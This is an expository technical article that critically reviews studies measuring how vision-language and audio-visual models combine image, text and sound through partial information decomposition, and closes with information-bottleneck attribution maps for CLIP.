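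The study measures accuracy separately and counts a reply as correct only if its first token is the correct letter. A reply that opens with "The answer is" counts as wrong, so a model that doesn't follow the instruction can score 0 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. InstructBLIP and Fuyu often reply in sentences.

### The image without the answer options

When a model is tested on the image alone, noise replaces all of the text, including the options and the instruction to reply with a letter. A model that receives only the map of Massachusetts therefore has no information about which letter to choose or that it should reply with a letter. If the model puts little probability on the letters, step 4 turns its prediction into an even split. This may be why all four models gave each letter a probability of 0.25 from the image alone in the first section's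 car-and-window example, which is a Reefknot question.

Xiu and colleagues don't discuss what this does to the decomposition, but the consequence follows from the identities in the first section. I(V;Y) equals R + U_V, and neither part can be negative. If I(V;Y) is zero, both parts are therefore zero, and the other two become

U_L = I(L;Y)

S = I(V,L;Y) − I(L;Y) = I(Y;V|L)

Synergy then equals conditional mutual information, which researchers estimate by removing the image. If I(V;Y) is small but not zero, the two are still close. For example, if I(V;Y) is 0.05 bits, R and U_V are at most 0.05 bits each, so S is at most 0.05 bits below I(Y;V|L).

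This doesn't depend on which definition of redundancy is used. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) notes that, in one of its examples, the identities and the requirement that no part be negative can't determine the four values, because none of the individual or conditional mutual information terms is zero. On a multiple-choice test where the image alone predicts nothing, one of these terms is zero, so the identities and that requirement determine all four values.

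Xiu and colleagues report that R and U_V are consistently small, so they focus on S and U_L. But the small values may reflect the test format more than the models, since an option letter has no meaning without the list of options.

### Stable results and what they depend on

Xiu and colleagues checked whether their choices in steps 1 and 4 affected the results for four models on MMBench and PMC-VQA. They tried replacing the average vector with the last vector or with the maximum in each dimension. They also tried thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4.

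On MMBench, synergy was 1.112 bits for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.088 bits for Qwen2.5-VL-72B in every variant. It varied from 0.167 to 0.173 bits for Gemma3-4B and from 0.606 to 0.637 bits for Cambrian-34B. On PMC-VQA, U_L for each of the four models was identical to three decimals across variants.

Xiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust. The results don't depend on how one summarises the tokens, but such exact agreement also suggests that the vectors V and L have little effect on the calculation. This would follow from the previous argument. BATCH uses the vectors only to work out which images and texts go together under Q, the imagined distribution that minimises the total information. When every image-only prediction is an even split, the minimum is I(L;Y), and BATCH reaches it by making all the entries in its similarity matrices equal. The networks can do that without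 learning anything from V and L, and with only 50 to 100 updates they may not learn much anyway.

If so, researchers could get nearly the same numbers without BATCH by subtracting the average entropy of the predictions made with both inputs from that of the predictions made without the image. The stability is also weak evidence of whether an average vector summarizes a picture well, because the predictions come from the full sequence of vectors.

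The threshold check has a similar gap. Results that barely change between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 imply that few predictions had option scores totaling between those values. The check doesn't measure how many predictions had totals below 0.2 and so became even splits at every threshold.

### When the image alone appears informative

POPE is an exception to the small values of R, with many models showing sizeable redundancy on it. Since R can't exceed I(V;Y), I(V;Y) can't have been close to zero for those models. Xiu and colleagues suggest the redundancy arises because the questions are simple and concern common objects, so the image and the text can each confirm that an object is present.

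This explanation is hard to reconcile with the masking. If noise replaces "Is there a dog?", the model has no information about which object to look for, so a picture full of objects isn't evidence for "yes" or "no". The picture might still influence the answer, for example if models answer "yes" more often for crowded scenes.

Another possibility lies in step 5. The formula for P(Y) doesn't specify which of the three runs supplies the predictions to average, and the choice can affect the result. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 whenever either input is missing, whatever the question or picture, but says "yes" half the time when it has both. Measured against that even split, each masked prediction appears to carry 0.53 bits of information about the answer. The overlap would count as redundancy, even though neither prediction depends on its input.

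The same problem could explain an odd result in the Reefknot example. U_V was 0.57 for Gemma3-4B and 0.60 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even though the image alone produced even splits. An even split can differ from P(Y) only if P(Y) is uneven, and the difference then reflects the model's general preference for certain letters, not anything in the photograph.

The example also gives Gemma3-4B a U_L of 1.87, which brings its total to 2.44, above the ceiling of 2 bits for four options. The ceiling applies to averages over many questions, and a score for a single question can exceed it. But Xiu and colleagues define the decomposition for a set of questions and give no formula for a single one, so the values in their two worked examples are best read as illustrations.

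### Synergy and accuracy

The main quantitative result is a set of rank correlations across the 26 models. Spearman's ρ is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The first three columns of numbers give each quantity's correlation with accuracy. For the last column, Xiu and colleagues correlated synergy with the accuracy the models lost when run without the image.

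| Benchmark | S and accuracy | U_L and accuracy | I(V,L;Y) and accuracy | S and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.194 | 0.632 | 0.809 |
| POPE | 0.742 | −0.009 | 0.157 | 0.744 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.266 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.559 | 0.400 |

On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy (how much the image adds to the text) are clearly more accurate. On POPE, though, accuracy is barely related to total information, which measures how much a model's answers depend on its inputs overall.

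The results on the other two benchmarks, Reefknot and PMC-VQA, are weaker. The correlation on Reefknot has a p-value of 0.073, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Xiu and colleagues write that U_L becomes more predictive on these benchmarks. It is more predictive than on MMBench and POPE, but still slightly less predictive than synergy on both Reefknot and PMC-VQA. On PMC-VQA, total information predicts accuracy better than either U_L or synergy.

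Models that don't follow the instruction to reply with a letter could inflate these correlations. The strict scoring marks them wrong, and their low probabilities for the letters become even splits, which contain no information. They would then rank last on both accuracy and synergy for a reason unrelated to images. Two such models can't explain the result on MMBench, where the correlation among the other 24 would still be about 0.68, but on Reefknot it would fall from 0.357 to about 0.18. The 26 models also come from only 11 families. Models in a family share much of their design and training, so the p-values, which treat the models as 26 independent cases, overstate the evidence.

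Xiu and colleagues regard the last column as a validation because it confirms their prediction that models with more synergy lose more accuracy when the image is removed. If synergy is nearly the same as I(Y;V|L), this prediction was very likely to hold. Synergy would then compare the model's uncertainty with and without the image, while the last column compares its accuracy under the same two conditions. The correlation of 0.809 shows that the two comparisons rank the models similarly, which is useful to anyone who has access only to the models' answers. It doesn't show that synergy measures a process of combining image and text beyond the effect of having the image.

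### The Massachusetts map

Xiu and colleagues use the map question from the first section to argue that the decomposition can distinguish models that reach the same answer in different ways. Llama-3.2-Vision and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL had high synergy, while Gemma3 had none. Gemma3's text-only prediction strongly favoured Vermont, which gave it a high U_L, but with the map it answered correctly. Xiu and colleagues conclude that the first three models combined image and text to produce the answer, whereas in Gemma3 the image's unique information overrode a conflicting text-only prediction.

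The identities make this account hard to defend. U_V could override the text only if the image alone favoured the letter that stands for Massachusetts, and the image can't favour that letter without the list of options. Gemma3 must have used the map and the list together to find the right letter, which is what synergy is supposed to measure.

The pipeline can miss it, for example, in the exclusive-or version of the map question from the first section, where the options are Massachusetts and Vermont. Suppose two models always answer correctly with the map. Without the map, the first model gives each letter a probability of 0.5, while the second always picks the letter for Vermont. The table shows the decomposition, in bits, that follows from the masked predictions.

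| Model without the map | I(V;Y) | I(L;Y) | I(V,L;Y) | R | U_V | U_L | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always picks Vermont | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When they see the map, the two models give identical answers to every question. Without it, both are right half the time, so both lose 50 points of accuracy. Their true decompositions are also the same. For both models, the list alone doesn't predict the answers they actually give, and the synergy is 1 bit. But the pipeline labels the second model as relying entirely on the text.

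The error comes from using the masked prediction as a substitute for the text's information about Y, the answer the model gives in normal use. A strong preference for Vermont without the map does not help predict that the model will normally answer "Massachusetts". The calculation measures only the model's confidence without the map, regardless of which state it favoured.

Synergy therefore behaves like the entropy difference from the section on open-ended answers, which can miss a change from one confident answer to another. Gemma3-4B's result on the car-and-window question fits this pattern. The correct answer was "through", but the model gave "onto" a probability of 0.79 from the text alone and 0.24 with the photograph added. If the rest of the probability went to "through" both times, the model's uncertainty would barely change, from 0.74 bits without the photograph to 0.80 bits with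 it, while the divergence between the two predictions would be 1 bit. Xiu and colleagues assign the model zero synergy and write that it solved the question almost exclusively with its language prior, even though the photograph moved more than half of the total probability away from "onto".

### Two kinds of task

Averaged over all models, synergy makes up a much larger share of the information on MMBench and POPE than on Reefknot and PMC-VQA, where U_L is larger. Xiu and colleagues call the first two benchmarks "synergy-driven" and the other two "knowledge-driven". Accuracy is typically 20 to 30 per cent lower on the knowledge-driven benchmarks. They infer that combining image and text helps on all four benchmarks but can't make up for missing knowledge on the language side. Fang and colleagues also found high synergy on reasoning tasks and more language-unique information on expert tasks.

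The difference between the pairs is clear, and Xiu and colleagues describe it as a pattern in how models behave, not as a property of the benchmarks. The word "knowledge" is more doubtful, because U_L measures how firmly the text alone leads a model to a particular answer letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

Gemma3-4B, for example, has a U_L of 1.864 bits out of a possible 2 on PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images. Taken at face value, this means the model has at most 0.136 bits of uncertainty about its answer when the image is missing, which corresponds to giving one letter a probability of about 0.98 on a typical question. This could reflect medical knowledge, but a habit of choosing the longest or most technical option would produce the same value.

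Reefknot fits the label least well, because nobody can know how a particular car and window are related without looking at the photograph. Xiu and colleagues reason that understanding a word like "through" depends on the language model. But it is at least as plausible that the models struggled to see the relation and chose whichever option sounded most likely, which would also explain the lower accuracy. Comparing text-only accuracy with U_L on each benchmark would help distinguish knowledge from confident guessing.

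### Two kinds of family

Xiu and colleagues compared model families by the median synergy (S) and median U_L of each family's models on each pair of benchmarks, excluding InstructBLIP and Fuyu as outliers. They call InternVL2.5, InternVL3, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL "fusion-centric" because these families had relatively high synergy and low U_L. They call Gemma3 and Cambrian-1 "language-centric" because these showed the opposite pattern. Synergy fell for all of these families on Reefknot and PMC-VQA, but their relative positions stayed similar.

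A consistent difference across four benchmarks is unlikely to be random error in the estimator, but part of the contrast between Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 may come from how the models respond to noise. In the two-model example, the undecided model would count as fusion-centric and the other as language-centric, although both use the map in the same way. Similarly, a family that learned to hedge or decline to answer when it can't see an image would have high synergy, especially because step 4 turns a refusal into an even split, while one that always commits to a letter would have high U_L. Xiu and colleagues don't report how often the rule in step 4 applied to each model.

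This explanation can be only partial. If families differed only in how confidently they guess, synergy would correlate less closely with lost accuracy than it does on MMBench and POPE, where high-synergy models tend to lose more accuracy when the image is removed. On Reefknot and PMC-VQA, where text-only answers are more confident, the correlation is much weaker, so there is less reason to read the labels as descriptions of how a model uses images.

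The labels also describe families better than individual models. Cambrian-34B belongs to a language-centric family, but its U_L on PMC-VQA is 0.698 bits, close to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 0.665 and below Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 0.893. Its synergy on MMBench is 0.630 bits, lower than that of both Qwen models but nearly four times that of Gemma3-4B.

### Larger models

Larger models might rely more on the text because their language models are larger and store more knowledge. Xiu and colleagues tested this on MMBench and POPE with five model families, each in three sizes. The table shows the change from one size to the next, in percentage points. The last two columns refer to each part's share of the information.

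| Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Share of S | Share of U_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 to 7 | +11.9 | +11.9 | −6.5 |
| | 7 to 72 | +3.1 | +14.8 | −9.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2 to 7 | +5.7 | +0.6 | +8.4 |
| | 7 to 72 | −3.9 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 to 7 | +1.3 | −6.3 | +1.0 |
| | 7 to 72 | +2.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 2 to 8 | +7.3 | +36.8 | −55.6 |
| | 8 to 78 | +3.6 | +10.6 | +3.8 |
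| InternVL3 | 2 to 8 | +2.7 | +2.5 | −6.2 |
| | 8 to 78 | +6.4 | +4.6 | −10.3 |

The share of U_L fell in six of the ten steps, so larger models don't generally rely more on the text. The share of synergy rose in nine, though in two of those it rose by less than a point. Across the ten steps, the change in accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the change in synergy and −0.42 with the change in U_L. This supports the claim that gains in accuracy go with gains in synergy, but ten steps are few and there are exceptions. For example, Qwen2.5-VL gained accuracy from 3 to 7 billion parameters while its share of synergy fell by 6.3 points.

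U_L fell by 55.6 points between the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2.5, while synergy rose by only 36.8, so the combined share of R and U_V must have grown by about 19 points. Much of that growth may have been on POPE, since it is the benchmark with sizeable redundancy.

A larger model is also usually more certain when it has both inputs, and lower uncertainty raises I(V,L;Y). If its uncertainty without the image stays the same, the whole increase counts as synergy. Better image recognition, better reading of the question, or higher confidence alone would each have this effect.

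### Training checkpoints of LLaVA-1.5

Xiu and colleagues also studied when synergy appears during training. They retrained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, following the original recipe. The first stage trains only the projector. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, trains both the projector and the language model on examples of instructions and replies about images. They saved four evenly spaced checkpoints in each stage and decomposed each checkpoint's answers on MMBench and PMC-VQA.

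Synergy and U_L stayed low and flat throughout the first stage and rose markedly in the second. By the end, synergy was the largest part in the 7-billion-parameter model, while U_L was by far the largest in the 13-billion-parameter model. Xiu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to combine image and text mainly during visual instruction tuning.

A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the model may not have replied with letters in the first stage, when U_L was low. The language model could already read the questions and options, and this stage didn't alter it, so one would expect it to favour some options from the text alone, as it did later. A U_L near zero could mean that it had no preferences, but if it didn't reply with letters, step 4 would turn its predictions into even splits, and all four parts would be zero regardless of what it had understood. Part of the rise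 in the second stage would then come from the model learning to follow the instruction about the format. The proportion of even splits at each checkpoint would show how much this matters.

U_L grew more in the larger LLaVA-1.5 model, which also conflicts with the comparison of finished models, where larger versions generally gained synergy. LLaVA-1.5 has only two sizes, so this result may be specific to that family.

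Even the finding that synergy dominates in the finished 7-billion-parameter model depends on the method. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), which used a different estimator and questions from GQA, puts synergy below 2 per cent in the same model and attributes about 82 per cent of the final prediction to language-unique information. The two studies differ in both tasks and estimators, so the disagreement doesn't show which is right. But a statement such as "this model relies mostly on synergy" should specify the benchmark and the estimator.

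### Stated limits and open checks

Xiu and colleagues name three limits. As noted above, the method needs a fixed list of answers, and its single-input predictions come from masked inputs. The decomposition is also correlational. It describes how answers vary with the inputs, and its connection with accuracy or with the effect of removing the image doesn't identify the mechanism inside the model.

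The masking is a more serious problem than Xiu and colleagues suggest, because on most of these tests the model's prediction without the image determines how the information is divided between U_L and S. A change in how a model reacts to noise can move a full bit of information from one to the other without changing any of its answers in normal use.

Xiu and colleagues have made their code and data public, so others can test this. The most useful addition would be I(V;Y) for every model and benchmark, because synergy can differ from I(Y;V|L) by at most that amount. Repeating the text-only run with other pictures instead of noise, and averaging the predictions, would give a closer estimate of how much information the text carries about the model's answers. If Gemma3 still had high U_L and little synergy after that, the case for a language-centric family would be much stronger.

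## A second study: 20 models, video with sound, and a training test

Fang and colleagues carried out several of these checks in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They repeated the analysis on 20 vision-language models, adapted it to models that also process audio, and used the results to choose training examples.

### Repeating the decomposition

The 20 models come from seven families. Six of these also appear in the study by Xiu and colleagues, and the seventh is the newer Qwen3-VL. Two benchmarks, MMMU and MMStar, are also new. MMStar's designers tried to filter out questions that a model can answer without the image.

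The main patterns from the first study also appear in this one. Synergy exceeds U_L on average on MMBench, POPE and MMStar, while U_L makes up more than 60 per cent of the information on PMC-VQA, Reefknot and MMMU. Gemma3 and Cambrian again have the highest U_L. The rank correlation between synergy and the accuracy lost without the image is at least 0.798 on each of the first three benchmarks. On the other three, it is between 0.318 and 0.418.

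Even the individual values match. The table shows the eight that both studies report, in bits.

| Model | S on MMBench, Xiu and colleagues | S on MMBench, Fang and colleagues | U_L on PMC-VQA, Xiu and colleagues | U_L on PMC-VQA, Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.112 | 1.10 | 0.665 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.088 | 1.09 | 0.893 | 0.89 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.167 | 0.17 | 1.864 | 1.86 |
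| Cambrian-34B | 0.630 | 0.62 | 0.698 | 0.70 |

No pair differs by more than 0.015 bits, even though the two groups worded their instructions differently and trained BATCH with different settings. But both used the same estimator, the same kind of masking noise and the same threshold of 0.3, so if the noise distorts how a model answers, it distorts both sets of results in the same way. The match is good evidence that other researchers can reproduce the numbers, but weak evidence that they measure reliance on image and text.

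Some of the new values can't be right. A yes/no answer can carry at most 1 bit of information, but on POPE the four parts add up to more than 1 bit for 16 of the 20 models, including 1.38 bits for Gemma3-12B. Fang and colleagues also give the U_L of LLaVA-OneVision-7B on MMBench as 0.85 bits in their full results and 0.63 bits in a robustness check.

### Confidence and knowledge

The second study also reports each model's accuracy without the image, which helps clarify what a high U_L means. On PMC-VQA, Gemma3-27B has a U_L of 2.00 bits, so it is almost certain of its answers without the image, but it is right only 53.2 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is right 50.8 per cent of the time with a U_L of only 0.65 bits. The two models are about equally accurate from the text alone, so U_L mostly reflects how confident each model is in the answer option it picks.

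But the same figures support calling Gemma3 language-centric. In the two-model example from the previous section, the confident model and the undecided one lost the same amount of accuracy without the map. Gemma3-4B loses far less than its rivals. Without the image, its accuracy on MMBench fell from 78.8 to 77.5 per cent, while that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 85.4 to 74.2. Gemma3 therefore seems to use the image less on these questions, and its low synergy isn't only a result of confident guessing.

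Text-only accuracy on POPE is suspiciously high, ranging from 73.0 to 84.2 per cent. A question like "Is there a dog?" reveals little about the photograph, so either the choice of objects gives strong clues or something went wrong in the text-only runs.

### Keeping the question fixed

For models that take video, sound and text, Fang and colleagues treat the text differently from the other two inputs. Let V now be the video and A the sound, and let L still be the text, which they call T. They decompose only what video and sound add once the question is known:

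I(Y;V,A|L) = U_V + U_A + R + S

U_V is information that only the video adds, U_A is what only the sound adds, R is what either could add, and S is what requires both. The model gets the question and its options in each of three runs, once with the video and sound intact, once with noise in place of the sound, and once with noise in place of the video.

This removes the main problem with the image-only run, in which the model has neither the question nor the options. In the map question with shuffled options, for example, the whole bit counted as synergy between the map and the list. When the list is given, the map determines the answer, so the same bit counts as U_V. S then covers only combinations of video and sound, such as hearing which clarinet starts first and seeing where its player sits.

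The rule for predictions with little probability on the options also changed. A hard threshold could turn one of the three predictions into an even split while leaving the other two alone, and so create a difference that has nothing to do with sight or sound. Fang and colleagues instead move the prediction gradually towards an even split. If the K options received a total probability of m before rescaling, and τ is the threshold, then

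ρ = min(1, m/τ)

new prediction = ρ × (rescaled prediction) + (1 − ρ)/K

With τ at 0.3 and m at 0.15, ρ is 0.5. If one of four options has a rescaled probability of 0.90, it drops to 0.575, whereas the hard rule would have cut it to 0.25. When the total is just below the threshold, the probabilities now barely change.

The estimate may still include some of the text's contribution. I(Y;V,A|L) compares each prediction with the average prediction for the same question across different videos and soundtracks, but Fang and colleagues define their average over all questions. By the chain rule, comparing predictions with that average gives I(L;Y) + I(Y;V,A|L), so a model that ignored video and sound and picked the most plausible option from the text alone would still get a total above zero.

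### Questions about music videos

The test questions come from MUSIC-AVQA, a benchmark that Li, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Answer Questions in Dynamic Audio-Visual Scenarios* (2022). It has 45,867 questions about 9,288 videos of musical performances, with 33 question templates and 42 possible answers. Fang and colleagues selected 1,800 questions that depend mainly on sound, 1,800 that depend mainly on sight, and 1,800 intended to need both. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the most accurate of the three models they tested, with information in bits and accuracy in per cent.

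| Questions | U_V | U_A | S | R | Accuracy | Accuracy without sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly sound | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| Mainly sight | 1.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 79.0 | 77.0 |
| Both | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.004 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

The joint part S makes up only 13 per cent of the total on the questions intended to need both streams, and about 10 per cent in the other two models. Fang and colleagues call this a "sensory synergy bottleneck" and conclude that the models mostly use sight and sound separately and rely more on sight.

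The questions may be part of the reason. Removing the sound lowered Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's score by only 4 points on questions that supposedly require it. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026), which describes a model for this benchmark, lists "What is the first instrument that comes in?" among the audio-visual questions, but a listener could answer it from the sound alone. Some answers are also easy to guess. According to *Question-Aware Gaussian Experts for Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2025), a later version of the benchmark balances the answers better to correct a bias in the data.

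The estimator is another possible reason. R is almost zero in every row, although one would expect considerable redundancy in music videos, where a violin can be recognized by sight or by sound. As noted earlier, BATCH underestimates both R and S when it fails to find the best Q. That risk is greater here than with images and text, because the video and the sound each predict the answer to some extent, and the estimator's networks have to learn which videos and soundtracks to pair.

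The totals are also a problem, because the prompts that Fang and colleagues print have two or four options, which allow at most 2 bits. All three models exceed 2 bits on these questions, and the parts in the last row add up to 2.39. A free choice among 42 answers would allow up to 5.39 bits.

### Swapped streams and a changed question

Fang and colleagues also swapped either the videos or the soundtracks between examples. Accuracy fell much further with the wrong video than with the wrong sound, which fits the larger U_V. But swapping the video removes U_V + S and swapping the sound removes U_A + S, so S cancels when the two drops are compared. The swaps therefore support the claim that vision dominates, but help little in deciding whether S, the joint part, is really small.

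A second experiment changed only the question, keeping the same video and sound. The joint part rose clearly in the model's late layers for "Is the violin playing the high pitch?", but most of that rise disappeared for "Which instrument is being played?" A lower ceiling on the second question can't explain the drop, because a yes/no question already has the lowest ceiling of any real choice. This is only one example, but it suggests that these models can combine sight and sound when the question requires it, and that a small average S isn't necessarily a fixed limit of the model.

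### Scores for single examples

The training test needed a score for each example, while the decomposition describes a whole set of questions. Every information term in the formulas is an average over examples, so Fang and colleagues took each example's contribution to those terms and applied the same subtractions. For instance, example i contributes D( p(y|v_i,l_i) ‖ p(y) ) to the term for the prediction with both inputs. Averaging the per-example scores over a batch gives the batch's R, U_V, U_L and S.

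A single example's score can be negative, and it depends on the other examples in the batch. Fang and colleagues therefore average each score over 50 random batches of 256 and set negative results to zero. They treat the scores as diagnostics for ranking examples and say they aren't true PID terms. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* instead starts from a definition of redundancy for a single example.

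The language-unique score is the least trustworthy. Its formula holds the example's image fixed and averages over all 256 texts in the batch, only one of which is the example's own. A model could therefore answer a question confidently from the text alone without that example getting a high score. Fang and colleagues compared this formula with a version that holds the text fixed and found a rank correlation of 0.87, but that figure is for the synergy scores, not the language-unique scores.

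### The training test

If the scores contain information that simpler measures miss, they should help identify better training examples. Testing this requires changing a model, although the measurement itself does not. Fang and colleagues scored 3,000 MMBench training examples with the frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then trained a copy of the model with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, which they placed in the last fifth of the layers.

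The 746 examples with the largest share of language-unique information received a weight of 0.5. Among the rest, the 389 with the highest "gap score" received a weight of 3:

gap score = (1 − synergy share) × (1 − language-unique share) × F

F = min(H_V, H_L) − H_VL

H_V, H_L and H_VL are the entropies of the model's predictions from the image alone, the text alone and both together. F is set to zero if it is negative. A high gap score is supposed to mark examples where image and text together help a lot but the model combines them too little. All other examples kept a weight of 1.

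Three of the comparison versions used the same numbers of raised and lowered weights but assigned them at random, by difficulty, or by how much adding the image reduced the model's uncertainty, H_L − H_VL. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over nine runs for random weights and three for every other trained version.

| Training | MMBench | MMStar | POPE | MMMU | PMC-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
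| None | 88.3 | 60.7 | 86.4 | 54.1 | 53.1 |
| Equal weights | 89.1 | 62.0 | 87.2 | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| Random weights | 88.8 | 61.5 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 53.2 |
| Difficulty | 89.4 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| Image removal | 89.6 | 63.0 | 87.8 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Decomposition | 90.2 | 64.3 | 88.5 | 53.5 | 52.7 |

The decomposition did best on the three benchmarks with high synergy and worst on the two where models rely on the text. On MMStar, it outperformed image removal by 1.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 2.4.

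That comparison is the most informative because the two methods share the same main component. When the image alone leaves the model nearly undecided, H_L is the smaller entropy, and F is the image-removal score. The extra 1.3 points must then come from the two share factors and the choice of examples to weight down. The lead also depends on the settings. When Fang and colleagues weighted down 10 per cent of the examples instead of 25, accuracy on MMStar was 63.0 per cent, no better than image removal. They state that they used no evaluation data to choose settings, but 25 per cent was the best of the three values they tried on MMStar.

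The training did make the model depend more on images. On held-out MMStar questions, removing the image lowered the score by 10.8 points after training with the decomposition, 9.0 after training with image removal, and 8.2 after training with equal weights.

Results on other models were mixed. Compared with equal weights, the method raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on MMStar from 60.0 to 61.5 per cent, but lowered Gemma3-12B's from 56.2 to 54.3 per cent on MMStar and from 59.3 to 54.1 per cent on MMMU. Fang and colleagues suggest that the method can strengthen a model's existing tendency to combine image and text but can't create one.

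The scores may also have differed too little between examples to rank them usefully. Gemma3-12B has a U_L of 1.75 bits on MMBench, so its uncertainty without the image averages at most 0.25 bits. F is then close to zero for most examples. Weighting examples at random would show whether any uneven weighting harms Gemma3 in this way, but for this model Fang and colleagues compare the decomposition-based weights only with equal weights and with no training.

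## Information bottlenecks attached to image-text encoders

The decompositions described so far give totals for a benchmark or scores for whole questions, so they can't show where in an image the information is. Attribution methods try to do this by scoring how much each image region or word matters to the model's output. Some insert an information bottleneck, a probe that limits how much information one layer passes on, into a frozen model. Researchers remove the probe after the measurement.

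In *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) built such a probe, called M2IB, for CLIP. CLIP matches images to captions and doesn't write answers. One encoder turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the text, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how well the image and text match.

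### Noise at one layer

The idea comes from Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, who used it on image classifiers. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied it to BERT, a text model. M2IB takes every number r that the chosen layer produces and mixes it with noise:

z = λr + σ(1 − λ)ε

Here ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, σ sets the strength of the noise, and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 1 the number passes unchanged, and with λ at 0 only noise passes. CLIP's weights stay the same, and the method learns a new set of λs for each image-caption pair:

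1. Run the caption through the text encoder and keep its vector, e.
2. Start with every λ close to 1, so that the image passes almost unchanged.
3. Make ten copies of the image's features, add different noise to each, and let the remaining layers turn them into image vectors, g(z).
4. Adjust the λs by gradient steps to improve the objective below. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times.
5. At each position, add up the information that still passes, and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

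The objective to maximise is

average of cos(e, g(z)) − β × D( p(z|v) ‖ q(z) )

The first term rewards a good match with the caption. The second penalizes information about the image v, measured against a fixed noise distribution q, and β sets the weight of this penalty. A larger β blocks more of the image. The method maps the text by swapping the roles of image and caption.

In the original theory, the first term is the mutual information between z and the caption's vector. Wang and colleagues replace it with the log-probability of e under a normal distribution centred on g(z). For vectors of length one, this equals the cosine similarity plus a constant. The objective therefore weighs information against similarity, and because the two share no unit, no value of β is the natural choice.

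### From noise to bits

Calculating I(Z;V) exactly would require the distribution of z over all possible images. Wang and colleagues use a standard normal distribution, q, in its place. As with the blank-image test, the substitution can only make the result too high:

average of D( p(z|v) ‖ q(z) ) = I(Z;V) + D( p(z) ‖ q(z) )

For a single feature, with s = σ(1 − λ), the divergence has a simple form in nats:

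D = ½ [ λ²r² + s² − 1 − ln s² ]

For r = 2 and σ = 1, D is 0 bits at λ = 0, 0.04 bits at λ = 0.1, 1.18 bits at λ = 0.5, and 4.94 bits at λ = 0.9. It grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

The bound can be very loose. If a feature had the value 2 for every image, it would carry no information about the image, but the formula would still give 1.18 bits with λ at 0.5. Adding up the features also counts information more than once when several features carry it. Schulz and colleagues show a map with up to 3 bits per pixel on the faces of monkeys. Four pixels at 3 bits each total 12 bits, more than the 10 needed to name one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. The bits on a map therefore describe how much of the layer's content passes through the bottleneck, and they aren't comparable with the bits that a decomposition assigns to an answer.

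### Reading the map

A score of zero means that CLIP could still match the image to the caption if that position contained only noise. Schulz and colleagues point out that the model may still use the position when there is no noise. If a picture shows two dogs and the caption says "a dog", either dog may be enough for the match, and the bottleneck can discard the other. Wang and colleagues show examples in which M2IB finds every occurrence of an object, but the objective does not guarantee this.

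Positions are also less closely tied to places in the image than they appear to be on the map. Schulz and colleagues put their bottleneck at a depth where the features were still local. M2IB's bottleneck usually comes after the tenth of CLIP's twelve layers, by which point attention can have moved information between patches. A low score at a patch's position therefore doesn't prove that CLIP didn't need the pixels there, because other positions may already hold information from those pixels.

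The map also can't separate unique information from synergy. A decomposition needs two sources and a target, but M2IB has one source, the image, and uses the caption as the target. It finds the part of the image that matches the text, and has no separate answer to which image and text could contribute separately or jointly. In the survey by Wen and colleagues, bottlenecks address how much information a representation should keep, and partial information decomposition addresses what kind of information it is.

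### Tests on web images and chest X-rays

There is no correct map to compare with, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the highlighted parts matter to CLIP. They compared M2IB with five other attribution methods on 2,000 image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images, and on 500 chest X-rays with descriptions of the findings.

The "drop" test keeps mainly the highlighted parts of one input and measures the average fall in similarity, counting any rise as zero. The "increase" test gives the percentage of pairs whose similarity rises. The retraining test removes the highest-scoring quarter of the pixels or half of the text tokens, fine-tunes CLIP on the damaged pairs, and measures how much worse it then does on intact pairs than after fine-tuning on undamaged ones. Lower values are better for the drop test and higher values for the other two. All values are percentages.

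| Map of | Drop: M2IB | Drop: best other | Increase: M2IB | Increase: best other | Retraining: M2IB | Retraining: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | 1.11 | 1.12 | 41.55 | 37.41 | 10.59 | 7.66 |
| Web captions | 1.06 | 1.06 | 38.55 | 46.87 | 60.41 | 53.57 |
| X-rays | 0.55 | 0.81 | 45.92 | 35.08 | 38.70 | 25.46 |
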